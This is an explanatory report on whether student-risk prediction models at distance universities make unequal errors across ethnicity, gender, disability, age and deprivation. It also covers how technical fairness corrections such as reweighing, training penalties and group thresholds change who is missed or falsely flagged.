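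Checking combinations of characteristics makes the shortage of data worse. Three age bands, two genders, a yes-or-no entry for disability and five bands of deprivation make 60 groups. A module with 1,500 students would have an average of 25 in each, and few of those would fail. If the university tested every group at the usual 5% level, it could expect about three apparent problems by chance. Borchers and Baker observe that samples for combined groups in education are more often in the hundreds than in the thousands. A university could choose a few combinations in advance, ideally ones where students or tutors have reported trouble, and pool data for them from several modules or years.

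Merging outcomes can hide gaps, just as merging groups can. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) tested this on data on campus students. In one comparison, the gap in equalized odds was 0.23 when the analysis separated only dropout from all other outcomes, and 0.36 when it kept every outcome separate. Research on OULAD often combines failure and withdrawal into one label, which could also hide differences between groups.

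### Whether equal errors amount to justice

Some critics think all these measures leave out the most important issue, which is injustice in education and the wider society. Uttamchandani and Quick argue in *An Introduction to Fairness, Absence of Bias, and Equity in Learning Analytics* that nobody can discuss fairness meaningfully without discussing the racism, ableism and other discrimination that make education unequal. They add that bias comes partly from how people use a system's results, which comparing predictions does not measure. McConvey and colleagues cite the philosophical argument that equal error rates do not ensure equal justice when the basic structure of society is unjust.

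The opening example illustrates this objection. Suppose the university corrects the false alarms, calls the 70% of failing students whom the model flags in each group, and helps one in five of them pass. Failures fall from 300 to 258 in group A and from 500 to 430 in group B. Group B's failure rate is still 17.2 percentage points higher than group A's, down from 20. If many students in group B fail because the course materials do not work with screen readers, a model could predict those failures and have equal error rates across the groups even if nobody fixed the materials.

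Researchers who use the measures mostly accept that they have limits. Gardner and colleagues write that satisfying any one definition "is not a proof of fairness", and present their method as a way to find possible problems that need further scrutiny. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one.

Unequal error rates can still harm students, even though the objection shows that equal ones are not enough. If the model misses disabled students twice as often as others, fewer of them get a call this term, whatever the university does about its materials. Repairing the materials may take a year or more, and students now on the module need the call before their next deadline.

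## What audits of distance-learning predictions have found

An audit of a predictive model compares its errors for different groups of students. Few people can audit a distance university's live system, because this requires its past predictions and its students' personal details. Outside researchers usually train their own models on OULAD instead. OULAD does not record ethnicity, so comparing errors for Black, Asian and White students at the OU requires access to the university's internal records.

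### The Open University's audit of its own model

In *Learning Analytics and Fairness*, OU researchers Bayer, Hlosta and Fernandez (2021) examined whether existing models for finding students at risk of failing work equally well for majority and minority groups. They used the records of 35,067 students and evaluated the models on 32,538. They compared students by ethnicity, gender and disability, and measured both ranking and error rates. The predictions were slightly better for the majority group in every comparison.

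The researchers then trained a separate model for each group, for example one for women and one for men, but these models were neither more accurate nor fairer. In principle, separate models should help if the same clicks mean different things in different groups. They may not have helped because each had fewer records to learn from, or because the differences that matter most, such as whether a student works offline, may have little to do with gender or ethnicity.

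Fernandez, Hlosta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the BAME awarding gap at The Open University*, examined the OU Analyse model. (BAME stands for Black, Asian and minority ethnic.) The model predicted which students would not submit their next assignment, and at the time it used ethnicity as an input. It flagged Black students more often than students of other ethnicities. The researchers describe this as an error, which implies that Black students had more false alarms. The model was also much more likely to predict that Asian students would submit when they did not. The researchers consider this much more harmful than a false alarm, because a missed student may get no help.

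The paper does not give the error rates, so the size of these gaps is unknown, but it reports that the error for Asian students was very similar to the error for White students. If the model missed Asian and White students about equally often, Black students were the exception, because the model gave them more false alarms but probably missed fewer of them. Comparing White students with all minority students as a single group would have diluted this difference.

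Fernandez and colleagues suggest two explanations for the errors about Black students. The model may have learned from years in which Black students were more likely to fail than they are now, or tutors may have helped flagged students, who then submitted their work. The researchers found the errors about Asian students harder to explain.

The team also tested the model without ethnicity. Its accuracy did not fall significantly, and it became more likely to flag Asian students who might need help. The OU then removed ethnicity from the live model. The researchers do not report whether Black students received fewer false alarms after the change.

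Six Black students and six educators discussed the audit results in interviews and focus groups. All the students had expected the model to work equally well for every ethnicity, while all the educators had expected that it would not. After seeing the error rates, both groups worried most about students who needed help but were not flagged by the model. Their second concern was effort wasted on false alarms.

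### Where the gap between Black and White students opens

Black students may also have had more false alarms because more of them missed assignments. The false-alarm rate is usually higher for a group in which more students miss assignments. In 2019/20, 65.9% of BAME students completed a module at the first attempt, compared with 73.3% of White students, according to The Open University's *The awarding gap*.

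Fernandez and colleagues traced the gap between Black and White students through each stage of a module, concentrating on science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) modules that started between 2017 and 2020. The table shows how many percentage points Black students were behind White students. A fee deadline is a date after which a student who leaves owes more of the fee.

| Stage of the module | Level 1 (introductory) | Levels 2 and 3 |
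|---|---|---|
| Still registered at the first fee deadline | 10 | 2 |
| Still registered at the third fee deadline | 13 | 4 |
| Passed | 21 | 16 |
| Passed with a good grade | 25 | 33 |

On Level 1 modules, the gap opens early. Black students were more likely to be repeating the module or to live in poorer areas, and much more likely to withdraw before the first fee deadline, which the researchers link to money. Among those who stayed, Black students' average mark on the first assignment was 11 points lower. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for earlier education and deprivation, and grew to 18 points by the end of the coursework. They conclude that exams are probably not the main cause of the gap at this level.

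Black students start Level 2 and 3 modules with lower average marks from their earlier Open University modules. The gap grows slowly during the coursework, then widens sharply in the final results. Coursework marks explain much of the gap in passes but not the gap in good grades. The exam itself may widen the gap, for example through stress or bad timing, or it may expose differences that built up earlier.

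These base rates affect how the audit should be read, because they could produce a gap in wrong flags even if the model had learned nothing out of date about Black students. Suppose that 10% of White students and 20% of Black students miss an assignment, a gap similar to the one on Level 1. Suppose also that in each group the model flags 60% of the students who miss it, and that two thirds of its flags are correct, which is close to OU Analyse's overall performance at a threshold of 0.5. The model would then wrongly flag 3.3% of the White students who submit and 7.5% of the Black students who submit.

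The figures only partly support the idea that the model had learned from years when the gap in pass rates was wider. On Levels 2 and 3, the gap fell from 19 points on modules that started in autumn 2017 and 2018 to 8 points on those that started in autumn 2019. The pandemic had changed the exams and many students' working lives. A model trained on the earlier years could have overstated Black students' risk after such an improvement. On Level 1, however, the gaps stayed much the same.

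The gap also varied from module to module. Black students did relatively well on a few modules, including two in introductory mathematics, once the researchers accounted for students' backgrounds. Because each module has its own model, an average across modules could hide large errors on some of them.

The widest gaps are in marks, but the audit tested only predictions of whether students would submit. A model that predicts submission has no basis for flagging a student who hands in every assignment but scores 50 each time. Fernandez and colleagues recommend that a future evaluation also cover predicted marks.

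### Disabled students in OULAD

In *Calibrated early-warning models with fairness auditing and selective prediction*, Wu, Duan and Luo (2026) used the first four weeks of OULAD records to predict who would withdraw. They trained a model on 28,234 registrations and tested it on 4,359 from other runs of the modules. The model did not use disability, gender or age. When it flagged everyone with a predicted risk of at least 50%, 72% of the students it flagged did withdraw, but it missed 53% of all those who withdrew.

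The researchers audited all three characteristics and found the clearest differences for disability. The last column of the table gives the difference in percentage points, with its 95% margin of error.

| | Disabled | Not disabled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students: flagged | 24.1% | 16.5% | 7.6 (3.2 to 12.2) |
| Students who did not withdraw: false alarms | 8.6% | 6.3% | 2.3 (−1.1 to 6.1) |
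| Students who withdrew: missed | 49.6% | 53.2% | −3.6 (−13.6 to 5.0) |
| Flags that were right | 77.5% | 71.3% | 6.2 (−4.2 to 15.0) |

The audit provides good evidence that disabled students get more flags, but not that more of their flags are wrong, because only the difference in flags is statistically reliable. Even an accurate model would have flagged more of the disabled students, since the rates imply that about 37% of them withdrew, compared with 25% of the others.

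It does not show that the errors are equal either. Disabled students made up less than a tenth of the test data, and the margins of error are wide. The model might miss disabled students anywhere from 14 percentage points less often to 5 points more often than other students.

The result also depends on how a university uses the scores. If it contacted only the 10% of students with the highest risk scores, it would miss 70.8% of the disabled students who withdrew and 67.9% of the other students who withdrew. Disabled students would then do slightly worse than others instead of slightly better, though neither difference is firmly established.

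Riazy and colleagues reached a firmer conclusion in 2020 from the same dataset. They trained six kinds of model to predict who would pass, then retrained four without data on gender and disability. The models were right 86% to 97% of the time, which is very high for an early warning, but their inputs included the number of assignments submitted and total logins, which are complete only when a module ends.

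Depending on the model, the predicted pass rate for disabled students was between 0.67 and 0.87 times the rate for other students. Some of these ratios fall below the 0.8 required by the 80% rule, and Riazy and colleagues concluded that the small number of disabled students in the data had led to unfair predictions in some cases. But disabled students' actual pass rate in the test data was only 0.77 times the rate for others, so a perfect forecast would also have broken the rule.

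The models ranked disabled students about as well as others, with a difference in AUC of no more than 0.04. Riazy and colleagues considered it a weakness that this measure did not detect disabled students' low predicted pass rates. However, a measure of error should not detect a real difference. The ratio for disabled students varied somewhat more between models than the ratio of men's to women's predicted pass rates, which ranged from 0.93 to 1.08. This is at most a weak sign that predictions are less stable for small groups.

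### Gender, age and deprivation when the model predicts marks

Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, audited a different kind of prediction called knowledge tracing, which uses a student's earlier answers to predict whether the next will be correct. Adaptive learning software, which chooses exercises to suit each student, uses this technique. The researchers applied four neural network designs to 166,875 assignment submissions by 19,822 students in OULAD, treating each assignment as an exercise.

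The researchers used a mark of 70 as the threshold for prediction because nearly 96% of submissions had reached the pass mark of 40, leaving few failures to predict. They tested the models on 3,965 students whose records had not been used in training, and compared groups by ABROCA. To check whether each gap could be due to chance, they shuffled the group labels. Because they ran 44 of these tests, they applied a correction to reduce false positives.

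All four models predicted women's results slightly less well than men's. ABROCA was between 0.015 and 0.019, and women's AUC was 0.015 to 0.018 lower. In three of the four models, the gap remained significant after the correction. In repeat runs, the gap was not significant after correction in one or two models, depending on the random starting point.

For age, the models' ABROCA was almost as large, at 0.014 to 0.017, but none of these results was significant after the correction. The researchers found no significant gap for deprivation, disability or earlier education in any model. The finding on disability is weak evidence of equality, because the test included only 327 disabled students, with seven or eight predictions each.

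The results changed with the mark used to define a correct answer. At 60, the gender gap was no longer significant for any model. At 40, the official pass mark, the gender gap was about twice as large as at 70 and a deprivation gap also appeared, though these results depend on the few submissions that failed. Dang and colleagues point out that an auditor who tried only one mark could have reported any of three conclusions from the same records.

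The researchers ran the same audit on Eedi, a set of 15.9 million answers to school mathematics questions. The models predicted less well for pupils eligible for free school meals or related funding, while gender made little or no difference. The results from the two datasets may differ partly because the datasets measure poverty differently. Eedi records a pupil's own eligibility, whereas OULAD records only how deprived the student's area is, and a poor student can live in a better-off area.

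The OULAD part of this audit includes only work that students submitted. A student who stopped after two assignments contributes two marks and no record of having left. The results therefore apply to software that estimates what a student has learned, and provide little evidence about software that flags students who may not submit work.

Most of the models in two earlier audits also understated women's chances of passing relative to men's. In the data that Riazy and colleagues used, men passed about 5% more often than women. Six of their ten models slightly exaggerated this difference, while the other four predicted that women would pass more often than men. The older audit is Riazy and Simbeck's *Predictive Algorithms in Learning Analytics and their Fairness* (2019). All its models predicted below-average pass rates for women, whose actual rates were higher, according to the review *Learning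 analytics in support of inclusiveness and disabled students*.

### Online students in different parts of the Philippines

Ateneo de Manila University provides evidence from outside the UK. It taught all its courses online to students across the Philippines during the COVID-19 lockdown of 2021–2022, although it is not an open university. Internet access is much better in and around Manila than in many rural areas, so a model that ignores where students live might wrongly label those with poor connections as making little effort.

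Researchers tested this with the activity logs of 5,986 students. They trained five kinds of model to predict whether a student would get a below-average grade on a piece of work, using 27 measures such as how many files the student had opened and how long the gaps between visits were. The models did not use location. The researchers then compared the predictions for five groups of students:

| Where the student connected from | Students | AUC of the best model |
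|---|---|---|
| Metro Manila | 4,816 | 0.75 |
| Rest of Luzon | 580 | 0.74 |
| Mindanao | 138 | 0.76 |
| Visayas | 131 | 0.75 |
| Abroad | 49 | 0.77 |

The best model worked about equally well in every region, and its overall balance of right and wrong labels was similar too. The other four models also showed little difference between regions. The researchers had expected the digital divide to affect the predictions, but found no evidence of unfairness to any region.

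The result is evidence against the idea that leaving out a student's circumstances always produces unequal error. One likely reason is that grades were distributed similarly in all five groups, so the base rates were close. The regional groups were also broad, and a student in a provincial city may have a better connection than one in a nearby village. Small differences would have been hard to detect among the 131 students in the Visayas. Students whose connections were too poor for online study may never have enrolled, or may have received too few grades to affect the results.

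### Whether the same groups fare worse each time

The table lists the results by student characteristic. A gap counts as unequal error only if the model was wrong more often, or ranked students less well, for one group than for another.

| Characteristic | Evidence of unequal error | Evidence against it, or too weak to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | Bayer and colleagues; Fernandez and colleagues | None of these audits |
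| Gender | Bayer and colleagues; Dang and colleagues at a mark of 70 | Dang and colleagues at a mark of 60 |
| Disability | Bayer and colleagues | Wu and colleagues; Dang and colleagues; Riazy and colleagues |
| Age | None secure | Dang and colleagues |
| Deprivation | Dang and colleagues at a mark of 40, uncorrected | Dang and colleagues at a mark of 70 |
| Region | None | The Philippine comparison |

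The evidence for unequal error is strongest for ethnicity, but it comes from one university, the OU, whose report does not give the error rates. Research on American universities gives it some support. AERA reports that models of college success wrongly predicted failure for 19% of Black students and 21% of Hispanic students, compared with 12% of White and 6% of Asian students. Black students apparently also had more false alarms than White students at the OU. The comparison for Asian students is less certain, because "Asian" covers different communities in the US and the UK.

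Audits have consistently found that models flag disabled students at a higher rate. Disabled students in OULAD withdrew more often and passed less often, and models reproduced this pattern whether or not they were given students' disability status. It is still unclear whether the models also make more mistakes about disabled students.

Where the researchers published figures, the gaps between groups are small compared with the models' general error. Wu and colleagues' model missed about half of the students who withdrew, both among disabled students and among others. Even if it missed disabled students 5 percentage points more often, a disabled student who was about to leave would be far more likely to be missed because of the model's general error than because of the gap. In Dang and colleagues' audit, the models' error rates for men and women differed by less than 2 percentage points at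 a threshold of 0.5. A university that wanted to help more disabled students or women would probably help more of them by reducing the number of students its model misses in every group than by closing the gaps.

A model with a small overall gap between groups can still have a large gap in one area. Using Eedi's school data, Dang and colleagues measured the gap in prediction performance between poorer and better-off pupils on each of 195 mathematical skills. The most accurate model had an ABROCA of 0.023 overall but 0.122 on the worst skill. Some of this variation is due to chance, because each skill has fewer answers than the whole dataset, but up to 39 skills had gaps that chance was unlikely to explain. Similarly, a distance university's model could work fairly overall but badly for one group on one module.

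### How much rests on one university

Wu, Dang, Riazy and their colleagues all used OULAD, so their audits do not independently confirm one another. If the disabled students on its seven modules in 2013 and 2014 were unusual, all three audits are affected. By 2022/23, disabled students made up a much larger share of the OU's students than of Wu and colleagues' test data, so an audit of recent students would be more precise and might well give a different answer.

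In *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks*, Ma and Zhang (2026) tested whether models trained on some of OULAD's 22 module runs could predict results on a run they had not seen. A simple model explained 47% of the variation in results when they mixed all the runs together, and 41% when they held back whole runs. Four of the other six educational datasets failed this check or lacked the information to run it. The patterns in OULAD are therefore not specific to single modules, but the test does not show that they hold for other years or universities, or that they hold equally well for different groups of students.

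The OU's internal audits use newer records and include ethnicity, but outsiders cannot repeat them. *Learning Analytics as a Weapon in the Fight Against Awarding Gaps* (Bayer, 2023) described a dashboard that shows educators where awarding gaps arise. Bayer completed a doctorate on OU Analyse and these gaps in September 2025, according to the Open University's *Closing the gap*. A government-funded project at the university was also preparing a framework for the responsible use of learning analytics, according to the Open University's *Promoting Equity in Higher Education*. The most useful addition would be a table of false alarms and missed students by ethnicity for the version of the model that no longer uses ethnicity.

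There appear to be no published audits of unequal error from the University of South Africa, Spain's UNED, the Open University of Catalonia, India's Indira Gandhi National Open University, Turkey's Anadolu University or Indonesia's Universitas Terbuka. Some of these institutions are far larger than the OU. Their students may share a phone, lose power for hours or study in a second or third language, so results from Milton Keynes or Manila cannot establish how accurate a model's predictions would be for them.

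None of the audits compares errors for carers, shift workers, students in prison, people studying in a second language or people who work mainly from print. Yet offline study caused some of the false alarms described in the OU's interviews.

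## Technical corrections and what they change

A university whose audit finds unequal errors can try to correct them by changing the records before training, adding a fairness goal during training, or adjusting the scores and flags afterwards. Each method targets one measure of fairness, and these measures conflict when base rates differ between groups, so improving one may worsen another.

### Changing the records before training

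Reweighing gives some past students' records more influence on the model than others. Opoku, Pei and Xing (2025) explain in *Unveiling Accuracy-Fairness Trade-Offs* that a record's weight is the share of all students who got the same result, divided by the share of the student's own group who got it. Suppose 560 of 1,000 past students passed (56%), including 60% of those without a disability and 40% of those with one. The record of a student who passed would then have a weight of 1.4 (56/40) if the student had a disability and about 0.93 (56/60) if not.

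| | Students | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled, passed | 80 | 56/40 = 1.40 | 112 |
| Disabled, did not pass | 120 | 44/60 = 0.73 | 88 |
| Not disabled, passed | 480 | 56/60 = 0.93 | 448 |
| Not disabled, did not pass | 320 | 44/40 = 1.10 | 352 |

In the weighted data, 56% of each group passes, so there is no overall link between disability and failing for the model to learn. An error about a disabled student who passed now counts almost twice as much as an error about one who failed. This helps if the old records exaggerate disabled students' difficulties. But if 60% of disabled students fail again next year, the new model will tend to underestimate their risk, and more of them will go without a call.

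Suppression deletes a personal detail from the training data, as the OU did when it removed ethnicity from its live model. Deleting the detail has little effect when grades or clicks carry the same information.

The disparate impact remover keeps the other inputs but gives every group the same distribution of values on each one. It ranks students within their own group on each input, then replaces their values so that students with the same rank have the same value in every group. Suppose the median number of clicks is 900 among students under 35 and 1,300 among those over 55. Both medians might become 1,100. A 25-year-old with 900 clicks would count as having 1,100, while a 60-year-old with 900 would count as having fewer than 1,100, because 900 is below the median for that age group. The order of students within each group stays the same.

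This adjustment could suit the OU, where older students spend more time online than younger ones who get the same result. However, it would hide a real difference if one group was falling behind. The university must also know each new student's group to make the adjustment, so the method still uses personal details.

### Adding a penalty during training

Training normally searches for the model with the smallest prediction error. A fairness penalty changes the quantity that the search tries to minimise:

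total = prediction error + λ × (gap between the groups' average predictions)²

The developer chooses λ, the weight of the penalty. If the model predicts an average chance of success of 60% for one group and 50% for another, the gap is 0.1 and its square is 0.01. The penalty is λ times that square, so it is 0.1 when λ is 10 and 10 when λ is 1,000. A large penalty leads the search to a model with a smaller gap but worse predictions.

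Hounzinhin and colleagues tested a correction on Eedi's school mathematics data, using a neural network that predicts whether a pupil will answer the next question correctly. Pupils eligible for financial support answered correctly 8.2 percentage points less often than other pupils, and the original network predicted a gap of 4.8 points. Further training with a penalty removed 97% of the predicted gap but lowered the AUC from 0.719 to about 0.62, a loss of more than two fifths of the network's advantage over guessing.

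### Adjusting scores and flags afterwards

The simplest later correction is to set a separate threshold for each group. A university whose model misses many older students might flag students over 35 when their predicted risk of failing reaches 35%, and everyone else at 50%. It would then find more of the older students who are going to fail, but would also flag more who are going to pass. Treating students differently by age in this way may not be legal.

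Relabelling near the threshold, also called reject option classification, changes only the least certain predictions. The university might choose those with predicted probabilities between 40% and 60%. Within that band, students from the group the university considers disadvantaged get the favourable label, and everyone else gets the unfavourable one. Which label is favourable depends on whether a flag brings a helpful phone call or closes off a module.

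Calibrated equalized odds adjusts the predicted risk scores. According to *Predicting Early Dropout* (2021), the method tries to equalise one kind of error rate between groups while keeping the scores calibrated within each group. It does this by discarding information about the group with the better predictions. Suppose students who fail have an average predicted risk of 70% in group A and 60% in group B, and 40% of all group A students fail. The method gives a random third of group A a score of 40% each. This lowers the average for group A's failing students to 60%, equal to group B's. The scores remain calibrated because 40% of the randomly chosen students fail.

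This correction does not improve predictions for anyone in group B. In group A, a student whose risk score was 95% may now have a score of 40% and no flag, while another with an identical record still has a score of 95%.

### Four corrections on Open University records

Opoku and colleagues tested reweighing, suppression, the disparate impact remover and calibrated equalized odds on the records of 25,690 OULAD students. They counted withdrawal as failure and trained two models, a logistic regression (a formula that weights and adds up the inputs) and XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting. The nine inputs included total clicks, average score and the number of assignments completed. These appear to be totals for the whole module, so the study shows how the corrections work on data from finished modules rather than on the partial data available for an early warning.

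The two models performed similarly. The logistic regression flagged 70% of the students who failed or withdrew, and wrongly flagged 21% of those who passed. For XGBoost the figures were 72% and 24%. The researchers reported the effects of the corrections for the logistic regression only, in charts:

| Characteristic | Who had more false alarms before correction | Correction that worked best |
|---|---|---|
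| Gender | Men | Disparate impact remover |
| Age | Students over 55 | Disparate impact remover |
| Disability | Disabled students | Disparate impact remover |
| Deprivation | Students labelled more deprived, by a small margin | Suppression |

Some of the gap remained after correction, for example for the oldest students. Reweighing also kept accuracy fairly high and gaps fairly small. Calibrated equalized odds did worst for age, deprivation and disability, with lower accuracy and a larger gap than the other methods. It replaces scores at random, which could produce both effects. In the example of groups A and B, this replacement equalised average scores but removed every flag from a third of group A.

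The researchers conclude that a university can often reduce bias without losing much accuracy. For gender, they report a balanced accuracy of about 0.78 with every correction. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of passing students and the share of failing students that the model labels correctly. The rates they publish for the uncorrected model imply a balanced accuracy of about 0.75, and they do not explain the difference.

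The study also compared false-alarm rates across groups, when it was meant to compare how well the model identified students at risk of failing. The researchers chose equal opportunity as their standard for that purpose, but their "positive" class is passing, so the standard instead required the model to wrongly flag equal shares of passing students in every group. The charts do not show whether the corrected model missed equal shares of the students who failed, although the researchers consider missed students the more serious problem.

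### Which end of the deprivation scale is poor

The deprivation result has a further problem. OULAD assigns each student's home area to a band, from 0–10% to 90–100%, based on the official Index of Multiple Deprivation. Opoku and colleagues treat bands below 60% as less deprived and those of 60% and above as more deprived, but Kuzilek and colleagues, who published the dataset, do not explain which end of the scale is most deprived.

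The other evidence suggests that the low bands are the more deprived ones. The index ranks the most deprived area in England first. Its 2010 edition, which was current when the OULAD students enrolled, did the same, according to *Exploring Spatial Variability in the Relationship between Long Term Limiting Illness*. The Open University also numbers areas this way in its own research, where group Q1 is the most deprived fifth.

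Opoku and colleagues therefore probably reversed the labels. If so, their "privileged" group contains students from the more deprived areas, and the small disadvantage they found before correction affected students from better-off areas. That would be surprising, because Hounzinhin and colleagues found lower average marks among OULAD students from the most deprived areas, and groups with worse results usually have more false alarms. The result is not reliable evidence that the model disadvantaged either group. The finding that suppression narrowed the gap can stand, since the size of the gap does not depend on which group is called privileged. But a university that copied the coding into a live system could apply a correction meant for poorer students to richer ones.

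### Removing a real gap from the predictions

Opoku and colleagues tested corrections that left most of the model's information in place. Hounzinhin and colleagues examined a more drastic correction, which removes from the model's representation of students whatever distinguishes two groups.

The researchers used OULAD records of 27,814 students over 26 weeks. Their model represented each student by average mark so far, whether that mark was a pass, clicks and weekly activity, and used these measures to predict their values for the next week. The researchers calculated which combination of the measures best separated, for example, students in the most deprived 30% of areas from the rest. They then removed that combination and three related ones from the model in a way that prevented the difference from reappearing in later weeks.

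The table compares the real gap in average marks at the end of the period with the predicted gaps, in marks out of 100.

| Groups | Real gap | Original model | Model recalibrated for each group | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More and less deprived areas | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 0.1, in the opposite direction |
| Disabled and other students | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.0 |

After the removal, the model predicted almost no gap, although the actual gap in students' marks was unchanged. The result was the same when the researchers tested the model on module runs or a later year outside its training data, and when they assumed that marks arrived up to four weeks late.

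The predictions also became less accurate. For deprivation, the average squared error was about 11 times as large over all weeks. That figure overstates the loss of accuracy, because in 85% of weeks there is no new mark and the original model only has to repeat the old average. In weeks with a new mark, the squared error was about 1.7 times as large.

Simplifying the model did not cause this loss. When the researchers removed four combinations that the model hardly used, the error stayed the same. Removing four at random raised it, but by much less than removing the ones related to deprivation. The measures that separate the groups are largely the ones that predict marks, so removing information about the groups also removes information that predicts marks.

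Hounzinhin and colleagues give a formula for the smallest possible increase in squared error when a model that does not use group membership has to predict the same average for both groups:

minimum extra error = p₀ × p₁ × Δ² / R²

Here p₀ and p₁ are the two groups' shares of all students, Δ is the gap the best model predicts, and R² is the share of the variation in group membership that students' other data explain. For disability in OULAD, the shares are 0.902 and 0.098, the predicted gap averages 0.029 on a scale from 0 to 1, and R² is 0.004. The formula gives 0.019. The original model's squared error was 0.003, so its typical error would rise from about 5 marks to about 15, though the quiet weeks exaggerate this comparison too.

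For gender, the predicted gap was similar, at 0.024, but the extra error was only about 0.002. The measures that separated men from women had little to do with marks, so removing them added little error. A developer can therefore estimate the extra error before making the correction, though better programming cannot reduce it below the minimum.

The extra error also makes predicted marks too high, on average, for students from deprived areas and too low for the others. A tutor who calls the students with the lowest predicted marks will therefore call fewer students from deprived areas, even though more of them need help.

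This is strong evidence against forcing a model to predict equal average results for groups whose results differ. It is weaker evidence against corrections that aim to equalise miss rates or false-alarm rates, because those allow predictions to reflect a real gap. Reweighing carries some of the same risk as forcing equal averages, because it also weakens the link between group and result.

### When a college can change only the scores

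Many institutions buy their early-warning software, which limits how they can correct it. The vendor chooses the inputs, the outcome label, the training records and the goal of training, and its contract generally forbids the institution to inspect or alter the model. The institution therefore can't use reweighing or training penalties, but it can still adjust the scores it receives.

McConvey and colleagues tested what such adjustments achieve at their Ontario college, which is not a distance university. They could not experiment on the vendor's model, so they trained a replica on the records of 168,550 first-term students and then treated it as a model they could not change. The replica predicted at enrolment who would complete their programme within the permitted time. The results show what a college could do without changing the vendor's model, but the real product's exact error rates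 may differ.

The researchers calibrated the scores, then applied six corrections. Five used only scores, group labels and past results. The sixth also used the college's data on students to build a second model, because it could not query the first one. The table shows the results for age among 42,138 students whose records the team had set aside for testing. It gives missed students as a share of those who did not succeed.

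| Version of the model | Missed, under 25 | Missed, over 35 | Flagged, under 25 | Flagged, over 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 34% | 62% | 28% | 11% |
| Calibrated scores | 43% | 67% | 21% | 9% |
| One threshold, tuned for fairness | 49% | 71% | 18% | 7% |
| Separate score adjustment for each group | 43% | 68% | 21% | 8% |
| Relabelling near the threshold | 36% | 63% | 26% | 11% |
| Reversing predictions with a high "bias score" | 43% | 67% | 21% | 9% |
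| Correction with a second model | 43% | 67% | 21% | 9% |
| Group thresholds for equal flag rates | 12% | 16% | 52% | 51% |

The base model missed nearly two thirds of the over-35s who did not succeed. Calibration made the scores more reliable as probabilities, but the model also flagged fewer students, so it missed more in both age groups. Most of the corrections then changed little. Relabelling missed fewer students than the calibrated model only because it flagged more students in both age groups.

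The base model made the opposite error more often with younger students, wrongly flagging 12% of the under-25s who succeeded, compared with 6% of the over-35s. In Opoku and colleagues' study of OULAD, by contrast, the oldest successful students had the most false alarms. A correction that flagged fewer older students might therefore help at the OU, but at the Ontario college it would leave even more struggling older students without a call.

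Only the group thresholds brought the two miss rates close together, and they did so by flagging about half of all students. Advisers at the college can typically contact 8% to 25%. McConvey and colleagues calculate that with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term. That workload follows from the 50% target, which the researchers chose. A 20% target would have produced a manageable list, but it would still have flagged every group at the same rate, regardless of need.

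### Corrections that helped the wrong group

Relabelling and the second-model correction both depend on identifying the disadvantaged group. The researchers assumed this was the smallest group, which for residency was international students. But the calibrated model already flagged only 8% of international students, compared with 24% of domestic students, so international students were better off on the measure the methods were meant to equalise.

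Both methods widened the gap. Relabelling removed flags from some international students and added flags for domestic ones. The second-model correction changed 706 predictions, all for international students. It raised the share of struggling international students the model missed from 56% to 77%, so the supposed favour hid more of them from advisers.

McConvey and colleagues repeated the test after setting both methods to treat the group with the lowest predicted success as disadvantaged. Relabelling now cut the gap in predicted success from 16.1 to 8.6 percentage points, but the model missed 50% of struggling domestic students, up from 44%. The second-model correction changed nothing, because it could act only on a minority group.

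A different method, which reverses predictions that it scores as biased, narrowed the gender gap in false alarms by removing most of the flags. The share of successful students who were wrongly flagged fell from 3.4% of women and 6.9% of men to 0.5% or less for both. But the method now missed 84% of the women who did not succeed, up from 56%, and 73% of the men, up from 41%. A dashboard that displayed only the gap in false alarms would have shown an improvement. McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre".

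A college that has only scores and past results can detect such failures by counting missed students and false alarms for each group before and after a correction. But it cannot find out why the vendor's model underestimates a particular group's risk, or train the model on a better outcome label. McConvey and colleagues recommend that contracts require vendors to disclose who was in the training data and how they chose the inputs, share regular audits, and let the institution have the model retrained when its circumstances change. Individual colleges may have too little bargaining power to get these terms.

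Some published corrections are also impractical. The researchers rejected a seventh method because it could compare only two groups at a time. Even one comparison, between domestic and international students, would have taken months of computing.

### Repairing an estimate or moving an error

The case for correction is strongest when a model is wrong about a whole group. Suppose a model gives some students over 35 a 40% risk of failing, but 60% of them fail. After correcting the scores, a university with a limited number of calls moves 100 of them from younger students whose real risk is 52% to these older students. The calls now reach 60 students who are going to fail instead of 52. The correction makes the system fairer and more useful. It is also much quicker than redesigning a module, so students who enrol this year benefit from it.

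If the 40% score was accurate, the same change means the 100 calls reach 40 older students who are going to fail, instead of 52 younger ones. A university might still choose this, perhaps because calls help older students more or because it has neglected them for years. But that would be a decision about priorities, and describing it as "reduced bias" in a technical report would hide it from the students who lost their calls.

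Critics are largely right that relabelling and calibrated equalized odds move errors between groups without adding knowledge about any student. Their objection to such corrections applies less to recalibration, which uses past results to find out how the risk behind the same score differs between groups. In OULAD, recalibrating the model for each group brought its predicted deprivation gap to within 0.1 marks of the real one. The benefit is small if the model already uses the group label well. At the Ontario college, where age was one of the inputs, adjusting the scores separately for each age group altered only 23 of 42,138 predictions.

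The objection is hardest to answer when students differ in ways the university does not record. If a student who works from downloaded files has the same records as one who has given up, none of these corrections can distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires new information, which the university could give to the model directly.

Hounzinhin and colleagues recommend keeping predictions as accurate as possible for each group and dealing with fairness when deciding who gets help. They tested this in a tutoring simulation with invented students. For a single step of the simulation, they proved that moving a fixed amount of help from one group to another cannot narrow the predicted gap without lowering one group's predicted knowledge. When the tutor could give 9% to 14% more help and the rules prevented either group's predicted knowledge from falling, the knowledge gap narrowed and neither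 group lost. A simple rule that gave the extra help to the group that was behind worked about as well, and in one setting better.

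## What happens to students after they are flagged

A tutor who sees a flag decides whether to act on it, and the student then gets a call, an email or nothing. Both the harm from a wrong label and the benefit of a correct one depend largely on these steps.

### From the dashboard to the student

Suppose a tutor with 20 students sees three names in red on the dashboard. The first student has already told the tutor about a hospital stay and has an extension, so the tutor does nothing. The second has nearly given up, and a call leads to a study break instead of a fail. The third works from printed books and is almost ready to submit. The tutor spends 15 minutes calling her. She may be pleased to be noticed, or she may wonder whether the university knows something about her chances that she doesn't. The tutor may also remember the flag when marking her assignment.

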